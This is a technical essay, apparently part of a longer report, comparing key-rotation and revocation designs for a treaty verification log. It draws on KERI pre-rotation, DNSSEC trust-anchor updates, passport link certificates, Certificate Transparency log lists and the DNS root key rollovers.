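Three officials would still have to open their safes for every new log key. A proposed extension, *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, would let the holders of other keys appoint their own successors with a "rotate" file. In its example, any two of Alice, Bob and Charlie can sign for a project they share. The proposal would also let a single online key replace itself without the offline key's approval. That would save the officials one meeting every few years, but it seems unwise for a treaty log, because a thief who copied the log key could then appoint his own successor to it.

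### Publishing a hash of the next key in advance

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure, or KERI, doesn't rely on the old key to approve the new one. In *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, Smith (2019) objected that people whose identifiers come from an administrator are in effect renters, because they depend on the administrator's continued permission and the security of its computers. A government might have the same objection to a key registry that a rival helps to run.

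A KERI identifier can be the hash of the first entry in its own key history. The identifier then stays the same through every later change of key, and anyone with the history can check which keys belong to it. This restores much of what key-derived names offered. An attacker can't pass off his own key under another log's name, because he can't produce a first entry of his own that hashes to that name.

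Trust over IP's *KERI specification*, now in version 1.1, requires every entry that sets or changes keys to contain the public keys now in force and the hashes of the public keys that will come next. The specification calls this pre-rotation. For a log with one key at a time, the history might look like this, where H(K2) is the hash of K2's public half:

| Entry | Year | Key in force | Published hash | Key that signs the entry |
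|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2031 | K1 | H(K2) | K1 |
| 1 | 2036 | K2 | H(K3) | K2 |
| 2 | 2041 | K3 | H(K4) | K3 |

In 2031 the agency generates both K1 and K2. It uses K1 every day and locks away both halves of K2. In 2036 it generates K3, locks that away too, and publishes entry 1, which reveals K2's public half and the hash of K3's. A verifier hashes the revealed key, compares the result with H(K2) in entry 0, and checks K2's signature on entry 1. None of this requires K1, so the agency can change keys even if it has lost K1.

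If a thief copies K1 in 2033, he can sign checkpoints in the log's name and try to have witnesses cosign invented records. He can't appoint a successor, because entry 1 must reveal a key that hashes to H(K2), and he has neither half of K2. The agency can respond by publishing entry 1 three years early. Verifiers that have received it then reject new signatures by K1. Checkpoints signed between the theft and entry 1 remain in doubt.

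**A thief copies K2 in 2033, before the agency has used it.** This is much worse, because he can publish his own entry 1, which reveals K2 and contains the hash of a key X that only he holds. Under the rule that Trust over IP calls "first seen", a verifier keeps the first valid version of an entry that reaches it and rejects any other. If the thief publishes first, verifiers will reject the agency's version, and he will control every later change. If the agency discovers the theft in time, it should publish entries 1 and 2 one right after the other. Entry 1 puts K2 in force as the log key even though the thief has a copy, and entry 2 replaces it with K3, which he doesn't have.

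**If the agency loses K2,** nobody can change the log's key again, because no other key matches the published hash. K1 still works, so the agency can use it to close the log and name a successor log. If a thief then copied K1, the agency would have no key to shut him out with.

Trust over IP argues that an attacker's only remaining target is the place where the next keys are stored, since those keys aren't used to sign anything until they take over. That is true of the design, but only if the current and next keys are actually generated and stored separately. If an agency generates K1 and K2 on one laptop and keeps both in one building, a burglar could steal both.

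The specification reduces the danger from lost keys by allowing several next keys with different weights. One of its examples has five keys with weights of ½, ½, ½, ¼ and ¼, and an entry is valid when the keys that sign it have weights adding up to at least 1. Any two of the first three keys are enough, or one of them plus both lighter keys. Three senior officials of the agency could hold the heavier keys, and a court and the foreign ministry could each hold a lighter one. The agency could then lose two of its three keys and still recover with the help of the court and the ministry, which couldn't take over the log by themselves because their keys add up to only ½.

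A thief can use an old key to forge a key history long after the key leaves service. Suppose he finds a surviving copy of K2 in 2050. He can sign an alternative entry 1 and build a false key history on it. The inspectorate already has the genuine entry and will ignore his. A state that joins in 2055 and has only entry 0 sees two histories with valid signatures. Root files have the same weakness if a thief collects enough retired root keys.

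The agency could add each key change to the treaty log as an ordinary record. Witnesses' cosignatures would then cover the change, and a thief would need a quorum of witnesses to replace it. The record's position would also determine which key was in force. If the change to K2 is record 5,000,001, verifiers accept K1 alone for checkpoints of up to 5,000,000 records and require K2 for larger ones. KERI supports a link in the other direction by letting the custodian put the hash of outside data, such as the root of a hash tree, in an entry of the key history. Trust over IP explains that this endorsement stays valid after later key changes.

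### A waiting period for new keys

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks these signatures starting from a public key it already trusts, called a trust anchor. In 2007 there was no convenient way to update trust anchors on huge numbers of resolvers with many different owners. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) set out a method in which an existing anchor introduces a new one, but resolvers wait before accepting it. The method has since become a full Internet Standard.

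The recommended arrangement has two accepted keys. Key A is used for signing, and key B is kept in a safe. Suppose a thief copies A, uses it to sign a key list that includes his own key C, and publishes the list.

1. A resolver that sees C in a validly signed list starts a timer of at least 30 days and notes which keys vouched for C.
2. If it later sees a validly signed list without C, it cancels the timer. C has to start again from the beginning.
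3. If the owner revokes every key that vouched for C before the time is up, the resolver also cancels the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the resolver accepts C the next time it sees C in a validly signed list.

The owner therefore has about a month to notice. He marks A as revoked, signs the list with A and B, and adds a new key D. Only A had signed for C, so C's timer stops. B takes over at once because resolvers accepted it long ago, and D becomes the spare after its own 30-day wait.

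Only a key's own signature can revoke it. The thief can revoke A, which would help the owner, but he can't revoke B. StJohns added this rule because a thief could otherwise have removed B by publishing a list without it.

Resolvers must check for changes at least every 15 days, but an attacker who controls one resolver's connection can hide the revocation by showing the resolver only his own lists. StJohns concedes this and notes that a stolen key already exposed such a resolver to the same danger.

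An honest owner can also drop the old key too early. Hardaker and Kumari (2017) calculated how long an owner must wait before signing only with a new key, in a draft addition to the standard called *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*. Hardaker describes an attack on owners who wait exactly 30 days. If each signed list stays valid for ten days, an attacker can keep replaying the last list from before the change until day 10. The resolver then doesn't start its 30-day timer until day 10 and can't accept the new key before day 40. If the owner drops the old key on day 30, the resolver has no usable anchor until an administrator repairs it by hand.

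A treaty can allow longer delays than the internet can. If a new log key took effect only after 90 days, the inspectorate would have time to telephone the agency, and other parties would have time to object. The delay would be dangerous in an emergency unless the log already had an accepted spare key, so the treaty should require one from the start. The operators of the DNS root have used this method to change a key in practice, and their measurements are relevant to deciding how often to change keys.

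### Link certificates between national passport keys

Governments already replace their signing keys in the passport system, which other governments rely on. *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, describes how the system works. Each state has one national signing authority, whose key certifies the keys of document signers. Those signers sign the data on passport chips. A passport reader at a foreign border checks the chip against the document signer's key and that key against the national one.

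The rules distinguish how long a state may sign with a key from how long other states need to accept the signatures. For passports that last ten years, the periods are:

| Key | Period of signing | Period of validity for checking |
|---|---|---|
| National key | 3 to 5 years | 13 to 15 years |
| Document signer's key | Up to 3 months | About 10 years |

A national key may certify a document signer on the last day of its five years of use, and that signer can go on issuing passports for three months. Those passports last ten years, so the last of them expires a little over fifteen years after the national key was first used. ICAO favours short signing periods because a stolen key then casts doubt on fewer passports. But if the periods are too short, border systems have to manage many valid keys at once. ICAO published a newer edition in 2021, so these 2015 figures may be out of date.

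To change its national key, a state notifies the others at least 90 days ahead. It then issues a link certificate, which contains the new public key and is signed with the old key. It should wait two days before using the new key so that the certificate can reach border posts. A receiving state that trusts the old key can check the link certificate without contacting the issuing state. The receiving state needs a separate channel to confirm the first key it receives from that state, and ICAO suggests a telephone call or an email.

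The Netherlands publishes a link certificate of this kind, according to Privacy by Design's *Understanding the Passport PKI Trust Chain*. It also publishes a signed list of about 394 national certificates that other states can use. Privacy by Design names the United States among the states that will not rely on another state's list.

The passport system is the closest precedent for a treaty log, because states with poor relations still have to check each other's passports. It shows that governments can agree on rules for notice periods and the form of a handover, but not how faithfully they follow those rules.

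With passports, receiving states check each link when it arrives and then store the new key as trusted in its own right, so border officers never have to trace a chain of old keys, as a state joining the AI treaty in 2055 might have to. Under ICAO's rules, a failed signature check also doesn't by itself make a passport invalid, because officers can examine the document in other ways, but there may be no other evidence for a disputed record of a computing job.

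### When a thief names the heir

In all of these chains, the existing keys authorize their successors. If the custodian loses too many keys, it can't appoint a successor. A thief who gets enough of them can make his own key the successor, and a verifier that follows the rules will accept it because his signatures are as valid as the custodian's.

| Method | What a thief needs to name a false heir | Way to recover |
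|---|---|---|
| The Update Framework | Enough current root keys to reach the threshold | Below the threshold, the remaining holders sign a new root file. At the threshold, verifiers must get new root keys through a separate channel. |
| KERI (Trust over IP) | Enough of the next keys, before the custodian uses them | After theft of the current key, the custodian moves to the next one. If it loses some next keys, it can use reserves. If too few remain, it needs a new log and identifier. |
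| DNSSEC waiting period (StJohns) | One accepted key and at least 30 days without discovery | If one sound key is left, the owner revokes the others and adds replacements. If none is left, every resolver needs a manual update. |
| Passport link certificates (ICAO) | The current national key | The state revokes the key and distributes a new one, which other states confirm through a separate channel. |

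Link certificates are the weakest of these against theft, because a thief needs only one key and the rules impose no waiting period on receiving states. ICAO calls revoking a national certificate "extreme and difficult". The state may have to announce the revocation in a list signed with the key it is revoking, because other states can't yet check any other signature. Revocation also cancels any new key introduced with the old one, even if the state did so before the theft.

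Spreading authority over several keys makes both loss and theft less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a custodian has a 10% chance of losing any given key before the next change. With a single key, it has a 41% chance of failing to make at least one of the five changes in a thirty-year treaty. With five keys, any three of which can authorize a change, the chance falls to about 4%. But the calculation assumes the losses are independent. A coup or the abolition of the agency could remove all five holders in a week, so some holders should be outside the agency, and perhaps outside the government.

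A thief who uses a stolen key to name his own successor key also gains less from a log than from a software update system. The Update Framework warns that safe recovery from the theft of a threshold of root keys is "nearly impossible", because the attackers have probably already installed malicious software on users' machines. Treaty verifiers don't install anything from the log. The thief can't alter earlier records, but he can add false ones and lock out the real custodian until the parties notice. They can then resume from the last checkpoint that everyone accepts, under a new key.

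Somebody has to decide where that point is and whose key comes next. When an agency reports that a thief has taken over its log, the thief can make the same claim about the agency and sign it with keys that verifiers accept. ICAO's procedure works despite this because each state already knows how to reach the others' passport offices by telephone or diplomatic courier. An AI treaty that relied on each key to name its successor would need to name in advance the people who could confirm a replacement key, and keep their names up to date for thirty years.

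## Letting an outside list decide which keys count

A trust list lets verifiers choose between a custodian and a thief who both hold valid keys. A list keeper publishes the public keys of all recognised logs, with dates and a status for each, and verifiers accept only what the current list allows.

A list keeper can retire a custodian's old key and add a new one without the custodian's help, even if the custodian has lost every key. The keeper can also remove a custodian that still has its keys. An agency that hides jobs from its log won't sign the retirement of its own key, so a design that requires its signature offers no remedy.

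The list also needs a signature. Google Chrome, for example, signs the lists of certificate logs it publishes. The list keeper's signing key is a more valuable target than any log key, because a thief who has it can replace every log key on the list. A treaty could protect the keeper's key with root files that need signatures from several states.

### What a log's status means to a browser

Google and Apple each keep a list of certificate logs, and according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), Firefox and Edge use Google's. Google Chrome puts every new log in a Pending state while it monitors the log's behaviour, and browsers ignore the log's SCTs during that time. A log that passes can then move through five further states:

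| State | SCTs the log issues from now on | SCTs it issued earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Count in browsers with an up-to-date list | Count in the same browsers |
| Usable | Count in every browser that enforces the rules | Count |
| ReadOnly | The operator has promised to issue none | Count |
| Retired | Don't count after the retirement time | Count if they are embedded in the certificate, but not on their own |
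| Rejected | Don't count | Don't count |

Qualified and Usable differ only because lists take time to reach users. A browser that has received no new list for 70 days stops enforcing Certificate Transparency. So 70 days after Google adds a log, every browser either has the log on its list or has stopped enforcing it, and certificate authorities can safely use the log. Apple has the same states and keeps a log in Qualified for at least 74 days.

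An operator who wants to stop taking certificates can ask Google to mark the log ReadOnly. Google then publishes the log's final size, so monitors can raise an alert if the log grows. A treaty list could also record a closed log's final size, so witnesses would know when to stop cosigning.

Retiring a log is the main penalty, and a certificate's SCTs from other logs limit the damage. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The logs must have at least two different operators, and at least one log must be in good standing when the browser checks. Suppose a 90-day certificate has SCTs from logs A and B, and Google retires A. The certificate still works because B is in good standing. If Google later retires B too, the certificate fails, although both SCTs are genuine.

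This backup allows Google to be strict. It can't tell deliberate violations from accidents, so it treats serious or sustained ones as deliberate and retires the log. A log becomes Rejected when its certificates have expired, its period has ended, or it fails its application, so Rejected isn't a harsher penalty than retirement. Google then drops the log from the published lists but keeps an internal record of its key so that nobody can use the key for another log. A treaty list could never drop a log like this, because verifiers would still need the old key and its dates to judge old records.

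If one company takes over another's log, Google's list can also record the previous operator and the time of the handover. Browsers attribute each SCT to whoever ran the log when the SCT was issued.

Google and Apple each decide alone which logs to accept. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* states that the Chrome team includes logs at its sole discretion and may remove them at any time, for any reason. Apple may also reject or retire any log at its discretion, and its published policy has no appeal procedure.

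### Two logs retired at two weeks' notice

Two DigiCert logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, had been issuing SCTs without adding the certificates in time. Google retired both in spring 2025, although nobody had reported a stolen key.

*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives the company's account. On 17 March Google emailed DigiCert about missed deadlines. DigiCert's operations staff looked into it the next day and saw no major problem. From 19 March the logs' servers crashed repeatedly because the database refused their connections, and staff spent a week restarting them and adding capacity. On 27 March DeBlasio, for Chrome, asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates until it had fixed the fault, and DigiCert did so that day.

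DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, announced the retirement on 31 March. The servers' error rates had returned to normal, but Chrome's auditing system was still finding a significant number of certificates with valid SCTs that the logs had not yet included. The cut-off was 14 April at 22:33:20 UTC, which gave certificate authorities two weeks to switch to other logs. Embedded SCTs issued before then would still help a certificate qualify if it also had one from a log in good standing. Most website owners did not need to do anything.

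DigiCert agreed with the decision. It had sized its databases by the previous year's volume, and new entries were arriving at two to two and a half times that rate. Alerts had gone off, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on them. O'Brien, also of Chrome's team, replied that delays of several days in investigating the reports had made the damage worse than necessary. A list keeper that monitors logs independently can notice a failing log before the log's custodian does, as Google did here.

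The same discussion shows why a keeper may hesitate. DigiCert also recommended closing its Yeti2025 log. The log had 1.25 billion entries, but DigiCert had tested the software only up to a billion, and a smaller log with the same code had just failed. DeBlasio agreed that Yeti2025 should close soon and suggested 1 July. Closing it at once would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025, and checking and distributing a replacement would have taken about 100 days. Yeti2025 kept running until it suffered unrecoverable errors. On 9 July, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced its retirement in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, with a cut-off on 24 July.

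If each data centre sent its records to two logs, a treaty inspectorate could retire a bad one immediately, because the other would still accept new records.

### An operator whose explanation Google didn't accept

Sleevi (2016), in *Pending CT Log Disqualification*, announced that Google's Chrome would not include the log run by the Chinese certificate authority WoSign because it had been available less than 99% of the time. WoSign called this unfair. Its own monitor in Los Angeles had missed many of the outages Google recorded, and it argued that a log shouldn't be blamed for network faults. Sleevi answered that under the policy only Google's measurements count. When another participant asked for the time limits used in the tests, Sleevi wouldn't give them and warned that a log operator could exploit rules that were too precise.

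WoSign could apply again, but only with a new key and web address. If it had kept the old key, SCTs issued during the period of trouble could have become valid as soon as Chrome accepted the log.

Chrome later accepted another WoSign log. Edgecombe (2017), in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*, reported that this log had signed an SCT in September 2016 and still had no entry for it fifteen months later. Ayer searched the public logs and found 18 such SCTs, including Edgecombe's. The company, by then called WoTrus, replied that either its key had leaked or its software had failed. After checking its servers, it believed the key was safe and blamed the software, though it admitted it had no direct proof. It then updated one database program. Sleevi asked how the company could rule out a stolen key if it had no logs from the time.

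*Upcoming CT Log Removal* (O'Brien, 2018) announced on 29 January that Chrome would stop recognising the log on 12 February. O'Brien cited the repeated violations and a reply that neither established the extent of the failures nor gave enough assurance that they wouldn't happen again. The announcement doesn't accuse WoTrus of bad faith. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists separate complaints about how WoSign issued certificates, but O'Brien didn't rely on them. Because the removal followed from lost confidence in an operator's competence and candour, it's weaker evidence of how a list keeper would deal with deliberate fraud.

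Google consulted others before acting in a similar case in December 2017. Sleevi (2017), in *StartCom Log misbehaving*, published evidence that a log run by the certificate authority StartCom was losing certificates, proposed to disqualify it, and asked for comments before setting a date. Less than five hours later, StartCom announced that it would stop accepting certificates after 24 hours. Sleevi noted that there was cryptographic evidence of the missing entries, unlike disputed uptime figures. Because its own signature was on the SCTs, WoSign could dispute only the cause of the losses, whereas in 2016 it could dispute Google's measurements.

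### Late changes and conflicting lists

Updating the lists by hand leads to mistakes. In 2025 somebody at Chrome set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one for two new Google logs, so they joined Chrome's list 40 days late. Two new DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list. agwa.name found no explanation, because Apple has no public tracker for its log programme. Sixteen certificate authorities used some of these logs too early and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. The authorities were partly at fault, because both lists had enough other Usable logs.

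Logs can also be removed from the list late. Valsorda took Tuscolo2025h2 offline while Chrome still listed it as Usable. DeBlasio then reported that his team was preparing software to move logs to Rejected automatically a week after their period ends.

Some verifiers can't receive changes to the list. Apple's *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* asked Google and DigiCert to keep several old logs running past their planned closure, because devices with older software, such as iOS 11.0, couldn't update their lists and would otherwise have run out of logs they recognised. Sealed treaty inspection equipment with a built-in list could have the same problem.

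In May 2020 Google was serving two versions of its list at the same time. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, had just announced that Chrome would retire DigiCert's CT2 log after a possible key theft. Case Taintor, an engineer at the payments company Klarna, replied on 8 May that his company had been having trouble since the previous evening. Two Google servers were returning different versions of the list, which differed in their entries for CT2. He suspected that this had happened before, and suggested tying each version firmly to its signature. A week later O'Brien pointed to a colleague's response, but the problem was not yet fully fixed.

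Nobody suggested that Google had done this on purpose. But a keeper can also send people different lists deliberately, and Google has planned to do so for a defensible reason. DeBlasio (2025), in *When log list users go bad*, described Android apps from McDonald's, UPS and several banks that crashed as soon as they were opened, affecting tens of millions of users. The apps used a third-party program that fetched Chrome's list at every start and crashed if its format was unexpected. By late January 2026 DeBlasio, in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, had confirmed that Google would identify clients that enforce Certificate Transparency with its list and serve them a frozen version with two "mimic" logs absent from the regular list.

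Treaty parties could not accept a keeper who sends them different lists, even for good reasons. The obvious protection is to record every version of the list in a dedicated append-only log, cosigned by witnesses whose keys the parties have exchanged directly. Parties could also compare the hash of the current list at every meeting.

An inspectorate would also need a different rule from browsers for handling a stale list. Browsers stop checking signatures after 70 days without an update. If an inspectorate did the same, anyone who could block its updates for ten weeks could then pass off forged checkpoints. The inspectorate should instead ask another party for the current list and suspend judgement on new checkpoints until it has one.

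### A treaty list and a party that objects

Google can remove a log in two weeks, and an operator who objects can only complain. States would be unlikely to give one government or company that power over their evidence, so they would have to agree on who may change the list. This is an inference, because browser makers don't vote on logs and so offer no precedent for a joint decision.

Suppose the treaty has twelve parties. In 2040 the inspectorate finds 18 signed receipts from State X's log for records that the log doesn't contain. X blames a software fault. The inspectorate suspects that the missing records described forbidden jobs and proposes to retire the log's key on 1 March. X objects.

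If changes to the list need unanimity, X can keep its key there by voting against its removal. Excluding X from the vote helps only if X has no allies, since a single ally can block the proposal. Unanimity would also hurt an honest custodian. If a thief took all of X's keys and X asked for a new one, any rival could refuse or demand a concession in return. The list would work only when everyone agrees, which would defeat most of its purpose.

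Under a two-thirds rule, eight votes are enough to retire the key for everyone. If nine states vote in favour, X must apply for a new key or leave the treaty. If X has four allies, the proposal fails by seven votes to five. A hostile group of eight could also retire the log of a state that had done nothing wrong, so X would want the inspectorate to publish its evidence and hear a reply first, roughly as Sleevi did with StartCom.

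**With separate national lists,** each state can retire a key without the others' consent. If nine states retired the key and three kept it, the same checkpoint would be valid in three capitals and invalid in nine from 1 March. Each state would still decide which keys to accept, but the two groups could no longer use the log to settle a dispute between them. The inspectorate would also have to monitor every log that any party accepts, as the monitoring company SSLMate does for certificates by following all logs that either Apple or Google recognises.

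Separate lists have worked tolerably for browsers. Apple retired CT2 with the same cut-off as Google, and certificate authorities have a commercial reason to use logs that both companies accept, because website owners want visitors from both companies' browsers. Under a treaty, this pressure would be weak. X might care whether its rivals accept its records, but it might be content with the approval of three friendly states.

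A qualified majority therefore seems the best of the three for a list that has to produce common evidence. The parties could reduce contested votes by requiring the inspectorate to retire a key without a vote when it has proof that anyone can check. Two signed checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect would be enough proof, and so would a signed receipt for a record still missing from the log after the deadline.

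However, a thief with X's key could fabricate either kind of proof to get X's log removed. Automatic retirement should therefore apply only to the key. X would be entitled to a replacement, and the parties would vote only on whether its agency may remain the custodian. In the example, the 18 receipts would be enough to retire X's key, whatever had caused the failure, but nine states would have to argue openly that the agency was dishonest if they also wanted to remove it as custodian.

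### Where the three designs part

| Design | What identifies a log | Who may appoint a successor | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the log and opening another | Its key | The custodian, using the old key | Whoever needs a record that fell between two logs |
| Each key naming the next | A lasting name | Holders of the current or next keys | The custodian, who may lose control of the log |
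| An outside list | The key or name in the list entry | The list keeper | Custodians and verifiers who had no part in the keeper's error |

A treaty can combine these designs, as Certificate Transparency already does with regular closures and an outside list. A treaty log could instead keep one name and one hash tree, let each key propose its successor, and have the list keeper confirm the change. In ordinary years the keeper would only copy what the custodian had signed.

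The treaty would still have to specify whether the old key or the list prevails when they disagree. If X's old key names K2 as its successor and the list names K3, verifiers can't accept both. If the list prevails, the parties can remove a successor key chosen by a thief, but a hostile majority could also replace X's key against X's will. Letting the old key prevail protects X from that majority but leaves the thief's key in place.

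## Does replacing keys on a schedule make the record safer?

Under any design, the treaty's parties have to decide how often to replace keys that aren't known to be stolen. Scheduled rotation protects the record mainly against thefts that go unnoticed. It doesn't make theft less likely, and each replacement carries its own risk.

A thief who copies a log key can sign with it for as long as verifiers accept it. A planned key change stops him even if the custodian never learns of the theft. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says that regular changes also keep staff in practice and that a shorter period of use leaves an attacker less time to compute the private key. It describes a week as probably too short for an internet naming key and 25 years as unwise. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), slides for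 South Asian network operators, adds that planned maintenance is safer than an emergency replacement.

However, each replacement needs a ceremony, a scripted session in which officials generate the new key in front of observers. They may list the wrong key, lose the new one or expose it to a thief. Every verifier then has to learn of the change, and some will miss it. Engineers disagree about how often replacement is worth these risks. Arends's *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* records what operators wanted after the first change of the domain name system's top key. Their answers ranged from a change every three months to a change only when needed.

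The best-known official guidance is the *Recommendation for Key Management* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fifth revision (Barker, 2020) suggests using a private signing key for one to three years, though verifiers may use the public key for longer. A short period limits the damage from a single stolen key, the time an attacker has to get past the key's protections, and the time and signed material available for breaking the key mathematically. Barker also warns that frequent changes can increase the risk when people distribute keys by hand, so fewer changes, made carefully, may be better. This warning fits a treaty well, because officials from rival states would probably insist on attending each key-changing ceremony.

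### Thirty years of keys in numbers

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the log key in any given year, and each replacement has a 1% chance of going wrong. Both figures are assumptions for illustration. Over a thirty-year treaty they give:

| Life of each key | Replacements | Chance of at least one theft | Average time left to an unnoticed thief | Chance of at least one failed replacement |
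|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0 | 26% | 15 years | 0% |
| 10 years | 2 | 26% | 5 years | 2% |
| 5 years | 5 | 26% | 2.5 years | 5% |
| 3 years | 9 | 26% | 1.5 years | 9% |
| 1 year | 29 | 26% | 6 months | 25% |

The chance of theft is 1 − 0.99³⁰ in every row, because there is always some key to steal. A thief who strikes at a random moment has about half the key's life left on average. The last column is calculated like the theft figure, so nine replacements give 1 − 0.99⁹. Most of the benefit comes from the first few replacements. Replacing keys every year instead of every three years shortens the thief's average time with a working key by only one year, but nearly triples the chance of a failure.

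With a single key, a thief could forge signatures unnoticed for about four years on average, compared with about five months with three-year keys. These averages cover all outcomes, including the most likely one, in which nobody steals a key. Rotation shortens this time by more than three and a half years but adds 0.09 expected failed replacements. The single key would be the better choice only if a failed replacement did at least as much harm as 40 years of undetected forgery.

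Suppose instead that the custodian notices every theft after a month and replaces the key at once. The thief then gets about a month under either policy, and three-year keys save only about three hours of forgery on average. Rotation is worthwhile only if a failed replacement does less harm than roughly 30 hours of forgery. Changing only the assumption about detection lowers this threshold from 40 years to 30 hours.

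The custodian of a treaty log could detect a stolen key quickly if the thief uses it openly. If he gets the witnesses to cosign an invented record, the custodian's next genuine checkpoint will conflict with what they have on file, and they will refuse it. With hourly checkpoints, the custodian would know within the hour. Rotation is most useful against thieves who avoid detection, either by saving the key for a future crisis or by showing a forgery only to a ministry that doesn't insist on cosignatures.

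The table's figures also hold only if a new key shuts the thief out. If he is an official of the agency, or has lasting access to its computers, he can copy each new key as easily as the first, and replacing keys gives no protection against him. The replacements can even make theft more likely. If each ceremony adds a 0.5% chance of theft, nine of them raise the chance of at least one theft from 26% to 29%.

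Missed updates are much more likely than failed ceremonies. With twelve treaty parties and nine key changes, the parties must make 108 installations in total. If each party has a 1% chance of missing any given change, there is a 66% chance that at least one installation will be missed. A telephone call would usually fix this, but until then the affected party would see valid checkpoints fail and might suspect the custodian of cheating.

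### The postponed change of the DNS root key

The best-observed replacement of an important key is that of the DNS root's key signing key, the trust anchor for DNSSEC. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the key, and resolvers worldwide have to hold a copy of its public half.

*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) follows the first change of the root key from beginning to end. When operators first signed the root in 2010, they generally accepted that the key should change after five years. Planning started in 2013, stopped while the US government arranged to hand over its oversight of the system, and resumed in 2015. ICANN generated the new key in October 2016, published it in the root in July 2017 and planned to start signing with it that October.

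Two weeks before the date, ICANN called the change off. Its planners had relied on the 30-day waiting method, by which resolvers accept a new key automatically, but they couldn't see whether resolvers had done so. A new protocol let resolvers report which keys they trusted. In CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), the protocol's author recalls having thought that it came too late to affect the 2017 change. But popular resolver software had already adopted a draft of it, and the reports reaching the root servers suggested that a significant number of resolvers had only the old key.

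Many of the reports were unreliable. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers reported keys that nobody had ever used for the root. Other sources seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an internet address. ICANN used the extra year to investigate and contacted software developers who had forgotten to add the new key to their programs. Researchers eventually estimated that the change would harm only a few users.

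ICANN went ahead with the key change on 11 October 2018. Resolvers may keep a copy of the root's keys for up to 48 hours, so any failures should have appeared within two days. According to slides from ICANN (2018), after 72 hours there were fewer than ten reports of problems, mostly minor, on Twitter, mailing lists and operators' forums. Two internet providers, eir in Ireland and Consolidated Communications in Vermont, had outages that might have been connected to the change. More than two weeks after the change, ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) reported that "only a handful" of resolvers were known to have had problems, and that all of them had recovered as far as ICANN knew.

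Before the change, planners feared that in the worst case up to 13% of internet users would be unable to look up names. Although nobody counted every affected resolver, and a handful of complaints is only a lower limit, a large failure would almost certainly have been noticed, because a resolver without the new key stops working for everyone who depends on it. Müller and colleagues also concluded that users had seen no major problems, using data collected independently at several points in the system. But they found difficulties at every stage, including a significant rise in queries to the root servers after ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019.

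The 2017 postponement also shows that monitoring can delay a sound replacement. ICANN could wait the extra year because it had no reason to think the old key was in danger. A treaty custodian whose key might already have been stolen would have to weigh ambiguous reports from verifiers much more quickly. The parties could prepare by asking every verifier to confirm that it has the new key, which is practical with a dozen known governments but not with millions of anonymous resolvers.

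### The change of October 2026

The second change took place on 11 October 2026, when ICANN began signing the root's keys with a key generated in 2024. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, and the notice gives no number. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, the step that caused the extra queries last time.

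Two ways of measuring readiness had given very different results beforehand. Wessels and Arends used resolvers' own reports, and in July 2026 more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had the new key. Adoption closely followed the same curve as in the first change. APNIC tried to count users instead, because one resolver may serve millions of people and another a single laptop. Its web advertisements made browsers look up specially named addresses. A resolver that supports the test answers or returns an error depending on whether it trusts a given key. In April 2026, the new key appeared to cover fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures.

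APNIC itself found this improbable. When a resolver returns an error, the user's software often queries another resolver, which may not support the test, so the result is weak evidence about the first one. After APNIC added a further query on 20 April to make the test stricter, the share of users who clearly had the new key fell from 17% to 12%. A further 7% clearly didn't have it, and many of the other results were contradictory. The resolvers' own reports were evidently more reliable, because if most users had lacked the new key, the change in October would have cut them off within two days, and ICANN could hardly have reported that it went as planned.

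Those reports also showed that in July 2026 about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked in 2019. For a treaty, this would be worse than missing a new key. A ministry without the new key rejects genuine checkpoints and will soon complain, but one that still trusts a retired key will accept a forgery from anyone who has kept a copy of the private key. The inspectorate should therefore ask each party to confirm that it has installed the new key and removed the old one from everyday use, keeping it on file only to check old records.

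Two changes are too few to establish a failure rate. If each had carried a 20% risk of serious failure, there would still have been a 64% chance of both succeeding. Both changes did, however, come later than planned. The first key signed for eight years instead of the intended five, and the second also signed for eight, although the plan after 2018 was to change keys every three years. Slides from DNS-OARC, a research group for DNS operators, still give three years as the plan for future changes. If a treaty promises three-year keys, its drafters should expect some to stay in use much longer, and shouldn't make keys expire automatically on the planned date.

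### Hardware that wears out before the treaty

Old signing hardware caused part of the second delay. ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules, devices built to generate keys, sign with them and resist attempts to copy them out. Wessels and Arends describe how the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the ceremonies in 2021 and how in-person ceremonies resumed in 2022. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it before use because the modules had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. It then moved to another vendor's modules and generated a replacement key.

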